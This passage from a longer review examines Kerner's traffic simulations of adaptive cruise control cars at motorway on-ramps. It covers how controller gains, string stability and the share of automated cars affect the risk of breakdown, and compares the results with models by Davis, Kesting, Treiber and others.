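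On a real ramp, some drivers merge at the speed of the traffic and others more slowly. ACC cars would stand out most on long ramps, where drivers have room to accelerate, and least on short ones. The outcome also depends on whether the ACC driver sees the merging car and takes over. Kerner accepts that different ACC settings might give different results, and that ACC cars that cooperate during merging could be less likely to trigger a traffic breakdown.

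## How the risk of breakdown changes with the share of automated cars

At a share of 2%, almost every ACC car is surrounded by human-driven cars. As the share rises, more cars from a ramp merge in front of an ACC car, which then brakes. But ACC cars also begin to follow one another, and a platoon of string-stable cars damps the resulting dips in speed. The risk of breakdown could therefore rise or fall with the share. In Kerner's 2016 simulations, it rises with some string-stable choices of controller gains and falls with others.

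The set-up is much like that of the 2020 simulations, with a single-lane road, an on-ramp, 2,000 cars per hour on the main road and half-hour runs. The ACC cars have a shorter time gap, 1.1 seconds, and the total flow stays well below the 2,667 cars per hour that a lane of only ACC cars could carry.

### Gains that reduce the risk

With K1 = 0.14 and K2 = 0.9, ACC cars make breakdown less likely. These are the results at a total flow of 2,320 cars per hour:

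| Share of ACC cars | Breakdown probability within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.375 |
| 10% | slightly lower |
| 20% | 0.1 |
| 30% | no breakdown |
| 100% | no breakdown |

If each probability comes from 40 runs, as in the 2020 review, the fall from 0.375 to 0.1 means 4 breakdowns instead of 15, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the benefit at a 20% share of automated cars is only a delay. In one run that got through the half-hour without a breakdown, traffic broke down after 47 minutes.

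Kerner attributes the improvement to long platoons of ACC cars, which can dissolve a dip in speed at the ramp as they pass through it. These platoons arrive more often when the share of ACC cars is higher.

That explanation fits an ACC share of 100% better than a share of 20%. If ACC cars are placed at random at a share of 20%, 64% of them have no ACC car directly ahead or behind, and another 26% are in pairs. Even at a share of 30%, only about 3% of ACC cars are in platoons of five or more. Single cars and pairs must therefore account for much of the effect at these low shares.

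ACC cars may help partly by taking up less road. At 2,320 cars per hour the average headway is 1.55 seconds, while an ACC car with this time gap needs only 1.35 seconds at 30 m/s. If 20% of the cars followed at that shorter headway, the human drivers would have as much room as in ordinary traffic at about 2,250 cars per hour. In the 2020 simulations, traffic without ACC never broke down at a flow that low. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, since a car already at the speed limit cannot close up, and the same calculation for a 10% share predicts a much bigger improvement than Kerner found.

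### Gains that raise the risk

Kerner then tried four other string-stable settings, from K1 = 0.2 and K2 = 0.82 to K1 = 0.7 and K2 = 0.55. With each setting, just 5% automated cars raised the probability of breakdown. Traffic broke down at lower flows as K1 increased.

Kerner attributes the effect to the hard braking after a merge described in the previous section, which gets stronger as K1 increases. Lack of space cannot be the reason, because these cars keep the same 1.1-second gap as the helpful ones.

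All four harmful settings only just pass the string-stability test. Their K2 exceeds the required minimum by about 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the helpful setting, so the harm might come from the thin margin and not from K1.

A footnote in the 2016 paper helps distinguish between the two explanations. Kerner repeated the favourable simulations with K1 = 0.1 and K2 = 0.55, which fail the condition by a wide margin, and got almost the same results. The table below includes an estimate of how much each ACC car slows after a merge. The estimate uses the control law with braking limited to 3 m/s², and assumes that the merging car holds a steady 30 m/s and that the gap after the merge is 19.5 metres, 13.5 metres less than the ACC car's target.

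| K1 | K2 | K2 required | Margin | Drop in speed after a merge | Effect on breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.5 m/s | less likely |
| 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 1.5 m/s | less likely |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.0 m/s | more likely |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.7 m/s | more likely |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3.8 m/s | more likely |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.5 m/s | more likely |

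The margin does not predict how a setting affects the risk of breakdown. The setting with the worst margin lowers the risk, and among the settings that raise it, the margin hardly varies while the harm grows steadily. The drop in speed ranks all six settings correctly. It also explains why the two helpful settings gave such similar results, because the one with the higher K1 also has a higher K2, which offsets it. This supports Kerner's explanation, with the refinement that K2 matters too.

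The six settings are not a clean test of whether the margin matters, because none of them combines a high K1 with a wide margin. A car with K1 = 0.5 and K2 = 1.2 would meet the condition with a margin of 0.57 but, by the same estimate, would still slow by 3.0 m/s after a merge. If a small share of such cars raised the risk of breakdown, there would be little doubt that the margin is irrelevant.

In this model, then, string stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for ACC cars to reduce the risk of breakdown.

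### Why a string-unstable setting can help

The string-stability condition describes only cars that are holding their desired distance, which explains the odd result for K1 = 0.1 and K2 = 0.55. At 2,320 cars per hour, the average headway is about 0.2 seconds longer than the ACC cars' desired headway, so most cars drive at the speed limit with more than their desired distance ahead of them.

The cars are also only mildly unstable. They amplify oscillations by at most 3% per car, at a period of about 40 seconds. Kerner notes that string-unstable cars give good results only for some gains near the threshold.

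String instability does matter closer to the flow limit. Kerner simulated a road on which every car had ACC with K1 = 0.5 and K2 = 0.2, the same gains as the failing platoon in the ten-car example. The total flow was 2,659 cars per hour, only 8 below the limit, so nearly every car was following at its desired distance. A dip in speed grew from car to car into a wide moving jam.

### Why the harm peaks and then fades

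For the mildest of the four harmful settings, K1 = 0.2 and K2 = 0.82, Kerner varied the share of ACC cars. The flow at which traffic broke down fell as the share rose to about 30%. At larger shares this flow rose again, and as the share approached 100%, traffic stopped breaking down. The other harmful settings followed the same pattern.

The risk of breakdown rises with the share of ACC cars because merges in front of them become more frequent, and each such merge causes a larger dip in speed than one in front of a human driver. With a ramp flow of 320 cars per hour, 160 cars join in half an hour. About eight of them merge in front of an ACC car when the share is 5%, and about 48 do when it is 30%.

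When all cars use ACC, every merging car has an ACC car behind it, yet traffic keeps flowing. A dip in speed is therefore not enough to cause a breakdown. The cars behind the ACC car must also keep the dip going, and in this model only human-driven cars do that.

A crude count shows why the peak might fall where it does. Suppose a breakdown needs a merge in front of an ACC car that has two human drivers behind it. If p is the share of ACC cars, the number of such merges is proportional to p(1 − p)², which is largest when p is one third. The simulations do not establish that two is the right number of drivers, and the peak would move to 50% with one driver or 25% with three.

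The position of the peak is uncertain. Kerner's 2020 review puts it at a share of about 35% and describes shares that high as unrealistic for the near future. Such shares are less distant now that most new cars in the United States have ACC.

A small change in the ACC coefficients K1 and K2 can determine whether the cars prevent breakdown or make it more likely. With K1 = 0.14 and K2 = 0.9, a 30% share of ACC cars prevents breakdown at 2,320 cars per hour, a share that simulations with other models of human driving had also suggested. With K1 = 0.2 and K2 = 0.82, 30% is the worst share, and Kerner shows traffic breaking down at 2,305 cars per hour. A manufacturer could easily move from one setting to the other while tuning for comfort. It is therefore hard to predict whether a given share of real ACC cars would help or harm traffic, even if the mechanism is right.

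### Capacity at 2%, 20% and 100%

The 2020 review gives breakdown flows for ACC cars with K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1.3 seconds. The first two rows repeat the figures from the previous section.

| Share of ACC cars | Breakdowns begin, cars per hour | Every run breaks down, cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,290 | 2,360 |
| 2% | 2,265 | 2,330 |
| 20% | 2,050 | 2,147 |

When 20% of cars have ACC, the flow at which every run breaks down is 9% lower than without ACC. That is a serious loss on a busy road, unlike the 1% loss when 2% of cars have it. The loss per ACC car is about the same at both shares, as one would expect if each car contributed to breakdown independently.

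Very few merges are enough to cause a breakdown. At 2,050 cars per hour, only 50 come from the ramp, so 25 cars merge in half an hour, about five of them in front of an ACC car. At 2,147 cars per hour, where all runs break down, about 15 merge in front of an ACC car in half an hour.

The space that ACC cars occupy explains almost none of this loss. Their headway at 30 m/s is 1.55 seconds, while human drivers at their maximum of 2,360 cars per hour average 1.53. On headway alone, replacing 20% of the drivers should lower the maximum by about 8 cars per hour, but the simulated loss is 213. The result also depends little on how traffic is divided between the main road and the ramp. When Kerner fixed the ramp flow at 320 cars per hour and varied the flow on the main road, every run broke down at a total of 2,150. A 20% share of TPACC cars, which can follow at a range of distances, raised both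 breakdown flows slightly, to 2,308 and 2,371.

If every car has ACC, the maximum flow is 2,323 cars per hour. This equals the flow limit for a time gap of 1.3 seconds, so merging no longer reduces capacity. It is still below the 2,360 cars per hour that human drivers reach in this model.

### Only automated cars, on two lanes

The results for 100% ACC are reassuring on a single lane, but less so in Kerner's 2023 simulations with two lanes. In those simulations, all the cars are automated and identical, and they can change lanes. They are string stable because K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.9 and the time gap is 1 second. The speed limit is 120 km/h. As the previous section described, when each lane carries 2,571 cars per hour and the ramp carries 720, a two-minute surge of six extra cars on the ramp leaves lasting congestion.

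Before the surge, 6.1 cars per minute move from the right lane, which the ramp joins, to the left lane. That is 366 per hour, about half the ramp flow, so the two lanes share the extra cars almost equally. In the congestion after the surge, only 2.8 cars per minute move to the left lane.

The drop follows from the gap a car needs to change lanes. Kerner's rules require at least 0.2 seconds of clear road ahead of the car and at least 0.6 seconds behind it. At 120 km/h, the car takes another 0.225 seconds to cover its own length of 7.5 metres, so it needs a gap of 1.025 seconds in the left lane. Gaps average 1.175 seconds in free flow, which is enough. In congestion, they shrink to about 1 second, while the required gap grows because a slower car takes longer to cover its own length. A car can then change lanes only where the gap is longer than average.

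With 2.8 lane changes per minute, only 168 cars per hour leave the right lane. That lane would then have to carry about 3,120 cars per hour past the ramp, above the limit of 2,939 for this time gap. The left lane would carry about 2,740 and have room for about 200 more. The queue lasts because too few of its cars can move into the free space in the left lane.

In three-phase theory, these lane changes count as over-acceleration, and the drop in their rate makes free flow metastable. The arithmetic of the two lanes gives the same result without the theory's terms, so this part of the argument is easier to accept than the rules for human drivers.

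### How close to the limit?

Before the surge, the road beyond the ramp carries 2 × 2,571 + 720 = 5,862 cars per hour, or 2,931 per lane. That is 8 cars per hour per lane, or 0.3%, below the limit. During the two-minute surge, the flow exceeds the limit, and about five more cars arrive than the road can carry. Even if both lanes then flowed at their limit, there is so little spare capacity that clearing those five cars would take about 20 minutes, so some lasting congestion is unsurprising.

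But overload does not explain everything, because the queue keeps growing after the surge. Kerner found that the lowest flow at which congestion, once started, would persist was 5,792 cars per hour, about 1.5% below the combined limit of the two lanes. At 5,772 it dissolved. Free flow becomes unstable by itself above 5,868, so the metastable range is real but only 76 cars per hour wide, which a road operator would hardly notice.

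A different lane-changing rule makes the range much wider. Kerner added a condition that stops slow cars from moving in front of much faster ones, so the faster drivers would not have to brake hard. The table gives the ramp flows at which induced congestion persists even though free flow is also possible, all for a main-road flow of 2,571 cars per hour per lane.

| Road | Metastable range of ramp flow, cars per hour |
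|---|---|
| Two lanes, original rule | 650 to 726 |
| Two lanes, with the extra condition | 360 to 724 |
| One lane | 360 to 365 |

The extra condition makes each lane change gentler, but it also stops all lane changes to the left once the right lane is congested. The right lane then has to carry all the ramp traffic, and it has room for only 368 more cars per hour, compared with 736 if the lanes share that traffic. These two figures nearly match the ends of the range. The condition makes the road as a whole more vulnerable to congestion, which can now persist at a flow 6% below what the road could carry, while traffic in the left lane moves freely.

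On one lane, the range is only 5 cars per hour, which Kerner calls practically insignificant. So the metastability of fully automated traffic comes almost entirely from lane changes, and a platoon test cannot detect it.

Lengthening the time gap does not remove the problem. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, Kerner induced lasting congestion at about 2,070 cars per hour per lane, again within 1% of the limit for that gap. At the original flows, a single car travelling at 110 km/h instead of 120 also caused a breakdown as it passed the ramp, without a surge from the ramp.

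### String-unstable cars and moving jams

Kerner repeated the two-lane simulation with K2 = 0.75, below the minimum of 0.85 that these cars need for string stability. A temporary surge again left lasting congestion. Before the breakdown, the cars were farther apart than their desired distance, so no long platoons formed in which a disturbance could grow. Waves appeared only later, inside the congestion, where the cars followed at their desired distance.

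The 2023 paper also reports wide moving jams in traffic that it describes as string stable, but the traffic is not string stable at low speed. Below 36 km/h, Kerner changes the desired distance to 3 metres plus 0.7 seconds of travel so that stopped cars do not touch. With a time gap of 0.7 seconds and K1 = 0.3, string stability requires a K2 of at least 1.32, but the cars have 0.9. They are string unstable at the speeds where jams form, so ordinary string instability may fully explain the jams.

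### What the 2025 model changes

In 2023, Kerner concluded that over-acceleration through lane changes is a universal feature of traffic. Kerner and Klenov withdrew part of that claim in 2025. The cars in their model follow a rule like TPACC's, matching their leader's speed at any time gap between 1 and 2 seconds. With 2,000 cars per hour in each of two lanes, lane changes no longer produced metastable traffic. Slow traffic spread upstream from the ramp at a ramp flow of just 300 cars per hour, and it got slower as the ramp flow rose.

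The cause is how the cars follow one another within their lane. When one slows for a merging car, those behind match its speed and do nothing to regain speed early, so the slowdown moves upstream faster than lane changes can relieve it. The same happens in the left lane behind each car that moves over. Whether lane changes protect free flow therefore depends on the car-following rule as well as the lane-changing rule.

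Kerner and Klenov restored the protection in two ways. One was to lower the upper limit of the tolerated time gap from 2 to 1.4 seconds. At 2,000 cars per hour per lane, the average gap is 1.575 seconds, so most cars approaching the ramp then have distance to spare and brake more gently. The other was the small extra acceleration described in the previous section, which here applies from 80 km/h. The ramp flows at which traffic could be either free or congested were:

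| Change to the cars | One lane | Two lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none |
| Upper limit of 1.4 seconds | 217 to 372 | 430 to 721 |
| Extra acceleration | 293 to 648 | 517 to 1,142 |
| Both | 280 to 807 | 525 to 1,324 |

The upper end of each range is the most ramp traffic that free flow can absorb. With both changes on two lanes, this maximum is almost twice as high as with the 1.4-second limit alone. The ranges are far wider than the one in the 2023 model, which spans 76 cars per hour, so congestion can persist at flows well below what free traffic could carry.

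The lower ends in the second row show that congestion persists from a flow of 2,217 cars per hour on one lane and 2,215 per lane on two. These values match almost exactly the flow of 2,215 cars per hour per lane produced when all cars keep a gap of 1.4 seconds at 120 km/h. Cars leaving the queue apparently settle at the longest gap they tolerate, while cars in free flow can travel closer together. An automated car that accepts a range of gaps may therefore help keep traffic free but do little to clear a queue once it has formed.

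Kerner and Klenov also argue that string instability and similar overreactions play no part in breakdown. They compared two versions of the model, one of which lets cars brake too hard at low speed. Traffic broke down after the same delay of about 24 minutes in both, and the overreaction only added moving jams to the queue afterwards. But the two versions differ only below 36 km/h, and the breakdown begins at higher speeds, so the delay could hardly have changed. The 2023 simulation with K2 = 0.75 is better evidence, because those cars are string unstable at motorway speeds too.

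## Whether the result depends on the model of human driving

Kerner's results for ACC cars among human drivers all come from Kerner's own models of how people drive. Researchers using other models of human driving have mostly found that ACC reduces congestion, in one case when only 10% of cars had it. But they also modeled ACC cars and merging differently, so the model of human driving is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

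### Fewer jams, but little help at the ramp

In 2004 the physicist L. C. Davis simulated a single lane of 600 cars, some with human drivers and some with string-stable ACC. According to a University of Michigan press release, *U-M physicist* (2004), jams disappeared when 20% of the cars had ACC, but ACC did not help when 10% or fewer had it. Switching a single car, the 188th, from ACC to human control set off a jam immediately at 30 m/s but slowed traffic only gradually at 15 m/s. The 20% figure does not account for limits on acceleration and braking. With those limits, about 30% of cars need ACC, according to Davis's follow-up paper, *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow*.

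Davis also simulated an on-ramp. When every car had ACC and the total inflow stayed below the capacity of the lane beyond the ramp, traffic kept flowing freely. When the inflow exceeded capacity, traffic slowed to a state resembling synchronized flow. Davis did not class this as congestion, because the flow was as high as the density allowed. Zou and Levinson likewise found that below capacity, throughput rose with the share of ACC cars, but above capacity, speeds fell and varied more.

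In mixed traffic, ACC helped only a little at the ramp. The follow-up paper uses flows of 1,426 cars per hour on the main road and 461 from the ramp, enough to cause congestion among human drivers. When half the cars had ACC, the congestion began later, but cars moved more slowly in it. After 500 seconds, the cars that gained most had travelled about 1 km further than they would have without ACC.

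Davis then had the ACC cars on the main road cooperate with merging traffic. Starting 700 metres before the merging area, they gradually opened a gap behind the nearest car ahead on the ramp. With 50% ACC cars, throughput rose by 18% compared with human drivers alone, and congestion on the main road almost vanished. With 30%, throughput rose by 13%. These gains fit Kerner's explanation, since a car that has already opened a gap need not brake hard when another car enters it, but they do not prove it, because an early gap also helps the merging car keep its speed. When total demand came close to the capacity of a lane of only ACC cars, congestion remained even if ACC cars on the ramp cooperated too.

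### ACC cars that follow more closely

In *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, Kesting, Treiber and colleagues found much larger benefits. They simulated a five-hour rush on a single-lane road with an on-ramp, where demand peaked at 1,880 cars per hour, more than the human drivers could sustain. A 10% share of ACC cars halved the total delay, and a 30% share prevented the jam.

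These ACC cars kept a time gap of 1.0 second, compared with 1.5 seconds for the human drivers. The ACC cars could also accelerate twice as hard, but most of the benefit comes from the shorter gap. At 120 km/h, the headway in this model is 1.71 seconds for a human driver and 1.21 seconds for an ACC car, so replacing 10% of the drivers raises the flow limit by 3%, and replacing 30% raises it by almost 10%. A 3% gain can halve the delay when demand exceeds capacity only slightly.

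This benefit would probably appear with any model of human driving, but not with the ACC cars in Kerner's 2020 simulations, which took up about as much road as the human-driven cars did. Kesting and colleagues themselves warn that the ACC systems then on sale might harm traffic if many cars used them.

A later study, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, has each ACC car change its settings according to the traffic around it:

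| Traffic situation | Time gap | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free traffic, or inside a jam | Default | Default | Default |
| Approaching the rear of a jam | Default | Default | × 0.7 |
| Passing a bottleneck | × 0.7 | × 1.5 | Default |
| Leaving the front of a jam | × 0.5 | × 2 | Default |

For safety, the milder braking makes the car slow down earlier as it approaches a jam. The other changes are meant to delay breakdown and to empty a jam faster. With the default gap of 1.5 seconds, a car leaving a jam would follow at 0.75 seconds, slightly less than the shortest gap in the ISO standard.

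The team simulated a two-lane road with an on-ramp and 10% trucks, and raised the flow until traffic broke down. They ran each scenario 1,000 times. A 20% share of ACC cars raised the average flow at breakdown by about 7%, and a 50% share raised it by 16 to 21%. In Kerner's 2020 simulations, a 20% share lowered it by about 9%.

Most of this gain also comes from the shorter gap. For cars 5 metres long, a calculation from average headways alone gives an increase of about 5.5% at a 20% share. When the ACC cars accelerated harder but kept their default gap, the maximum flow did not improve.

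### More cars, but greater sensitivity to the mix

In the 2010 paper *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Jerath and Brennan derived a formula for the density at which jams form spontaneously on a ring road without ramps. They treated a jam as a cluster that cars join and leave at certain rates. In their model, ACC cars differ from human drivers only in that they react more strongly to differences in speed, with a sensitivity of 0.7 instead of 0.4.

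Jams form at a higher density when more cars have ACC, so the road can carry more traffic. But this critical density also becomes more sensitive to the share of ACC cars, up to ten times as sensitive at very high shares as at very low ones. On a crowded road where nearly every car has ACC, a few extra human drivers could therefore start a jam, much as one switched car did in Davis's simulation.

The greater susceptibility matters only if traffic uses the extra density. At densities that human drivers could manage alone, ACC cars only add a margin of safety against jams. The factor of ten is also uncertain, because Jerath and Brennan chose the sensitivity of 0.7 partly to make the equation solvable. That value is slightly above the range of 0.4 to 0.65 that they derived from comfortable braking.

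### How simulated drivers react to a merging car

In Kerner's simulations, ACC cars cause breakdowns because they brake much harder than human drivers after a close merge. The other models treat human drivers very differently. The table applies each study's formulas to the earlier example, in which a car merges with a gap of 19.5 metres to the car behind and both are travelling at 30 m/s.

| Study | Initial braking, human driver | Initial braking, ACC car |
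|---|---|---|
| Kerner, 2020 | 0.35 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² (the limit) |
| Davis, follow-up paper | 10 m/s² (the limit), after a delay | 10 m/s² (the limit) |
| Kesting and colleagues, rush-hour study | 5.5 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |
| Kesting and colleagues, 2009 | 2.1 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

The ACC car brakes much harder than the driver it replaces only in Kerner's model, so the other simulations could hardly have shown the effect Kerner describes, whatever they assumed about breakdown. Davis's merging rule does not quite allow a merge this close, but ACC and human-driven cars also both brake at the limit after the closest merge it does allow.

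Kesting and colleagues partly agree with Kerner on this point. They think their older formula, the intelligent driver model, brakes unrealistically hard. Real drivers trust that the car ahead will not brake hard without a reason, and many follow less than a second behind it without an accident. The 2009 version therefore reacts mildly to a short gap when the two cars' speeds match. Engineers have built this version into test cars.

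Milder braking does not guarantee a smaller dip in speed. In an example from the 2009 study, a car merges 10 metres ahead of another at 80 km/h. The following car brakes at up to 8 m/s² under the older formula and at no more than 2 m/s² under the newer one, but its lowest speed is almost the same, at 68 and 69 km/h respectively. The dip also depends on how soon the driver tries to restore the gap, and Kerner's simulated drivers take about a minute. Recordings of drivers directly behind merging cars could show which model is most realistic without settling the argument over traffic phases.

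### Kerner's objection to the other models

Kerner's main objection concerns induced breakdown, in which slow traffic arriving from downstream leaves a lasting queue at a ramp. According to Kerner, models in which drivers have one preferred distance at each speed cannot reproduce this. In such models, free flow turns into a moving jam, whereas on real roads it first turns into synchronized flow. In a 2020 review, Kerner therefore calls forecasts from these models invalid and sets aside 45 listed publications, including the work of Kesting's group and papers by Darbha and Rajagopal and by Zhou and Peng.

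Davis's ACC simulations are not among the 45. Davis designed the human drivers to accept a range of distances at the same speed, as three-phase theory requires, and *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* includes work by Davis among the models based on the theory. Kerner therefore cannot dismiss Davis's modest gains at the ramp on these grounds. But the gains do not contradict Kerner, because traffic in that test became congested even without ACC. Davis compared the queues with and without ACC, not the chance that a queue forms.

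Kerner (2023), in *Breakdown in vehicular traffic*, argues that over-acceleration causes breakdown, rather than over-reaction by drivers who brake late and too hard. The simulated cars match their leader's speed at any time gap between 1 and 3 seconds, with an over-acceleration of 1 m/s² from 80 km/h upwards. On a road with two on-ramps 3 km apart, a two-minute surge of about 13 cars at the downstream ramp created a patch of slow traffic, which moved upstream and set off a lasting queue at the other ramp. In a separate test, one car stopped for one second and none of the cars behind it had to stop, which shows that the simulated drivers do not over-react.

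Induced breakdown is therefore possible without over-reaction. The simulation is weaker evidence about what causes breakdown on real roads, because the rule helps cars regain speed only while they are still fast, which builds in the two states. The flow past the upstream ramp was also 2,935 cars per hour, just 4 below the most that a 1-second gap allows at 120 km/h, so there would be almost no spare capacity to clear a queue there.

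### The critics' answer

Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010), in *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*, tested Kerner's objection with the intelligent driver model, in which drivers have one preferred following distance at each speed. They chose settings that make traffic metastable at capacity. At some flows, merging cars alone did not cause breakdown at the ramp, but a moving jam arriving from downstream did. When the ramp flow was low, the resulting congestion was light and uniform, without moving jams, a pattern Kerner had said such models lack.

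This is a good answer to the general claim that models with one preferred distance cannot reproduce induced breakdown, but it depends on the settings. With the other settings fixed, this kind of light congestion appears only if the maximum acceleration is between 0.93 and 1.3 m/s². Above that range, traffic becomes too stable to form waves.

Treiber and colleagues also ran Kerner's model with the range of acceptable distances narrowed to a single distance, and saw essentially the same congestion patterns. They concluded that traffic models do not need the range. But they changed only that setting, leaving the model's random accelerations in place, so the test provides little evidence about over-acceleration. *Microscopic driving theory with non-hypothetical congested steady state* (2013) names three other kinds of model with one distance per speed that can reproduce the theory's findings,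 one of them by Kerner and Klenov, and notes that supporters of three-phase theory have criticised some of these models.

The critics dispute the definitions too. A wide moving jam can look just like a moving patch of synchronized flow, so an observer must wait to see whether it passes through the next bottleneck. In principle, measurements at one place should be enough to identify a traffic phase. Treiber and colleagues also find Kerner's model needlessly complex. It uses 19 rules to update a car's speed, and it can produce waves that travel faster than 40 km/h. They know of no evidence for such waves on real roads.

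Both sides accept that bottlenecks matter. Treiber and colleagues cite a study by Schönhof and Helbing of about 400 congestion patterns on the German A5, all of which had an apparent bottleneck.

Kerner replied to Schönhof and Helbing in 2010 that the older approaches cannot explain the measured features of breakdown. In 2015 he still listed the intelligent driver model among those in which free flow turns directly into a moving jam, although Treiber and colleagues had produced light congestion with it, which does not fit that description. The 2020 review calls three-phase theory "incommensurable" with all earlier theories, a term from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Treiber and colleagues propose a more useful test, which is to fit each model to one set of traffic measurements, see how well it predicts another, and penalise models with more parameters.

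The 2023 paper makes the narrower claim that the standard models lose their metastable flow if their drivers do not over-react. The results of Treiber and colleagues are consistent with this, since their model produces only uniform traffic once the cars accelerate hard enough. Both sides can simulate metastable free flow, so the remaining dispute is mostly about why it is metastable.

### Which parts of the on-ramp mechanism survive

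The ACC car's sharp slowdown after a close merge follows from its control law, so it occurs under either theory of human driving, and the cars close behind must slow as well. The ACC car may or may not disturb traffic more than a human driver would, depending on how calmly people react to merging cars.

Metastable flow is necessary for the next step, in which a single dip in speed leaves a lasting queue at a flow the road could otherwise carry. This step does not require three-phase theory, because the intelligent driver model can also produce metastable flow. If free flow is not metastable and demand is below capacity, traffic recovers after the dip, and the ACC car delays the drivers behind it only briefly. Kerner's specific figures, such as the share of ACC cars at which the harm peaks, depend on the detailed rules of his model.

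Researchers could test the mechanism by placing ACC cars with Kerner's gains among drivers who follow the metastable version of the intelligent driver model. None of the studies compared here did so. In that version, a human driver in the merging example would initially brake at 2.8 m/s², almost as hard as Kerner's ACC car, so the ACC cars would probably make little difference. If the human drivers braked less hard, the ACC cars might again do harm.

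### Evidence from real roads

None of these studies measured breakdown on a real road with a known share of ACC cars. The two sides argue over motorway records that come mainly from roadside detectors, which register when a vehicle passes and its speed, but not whether ACC is on. Many of the records also date from when few cars had ACC. They are evidence about breakdown among human drivers and cannot show how ACC affects it. The tests of production cars by Gunter and colleagues and by Ciuffo and colleagues did not include a busy ramp.

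Researchers running a field study would need to know how many passing cars had ACC switched on, and they would need to observe many rush hours at the same flow. To reliably detect a fall in breakdown probability from 0.375 to 0.1, as in Kerner's most favourable simulations at a 20% share, they would need about 35 rush hours at each share. Detecting a fall to 0.3 would take about 600. If they waited for the share to rise as people replaced their cars, they would also have to allow for other changes to the road and its traffic over those years.
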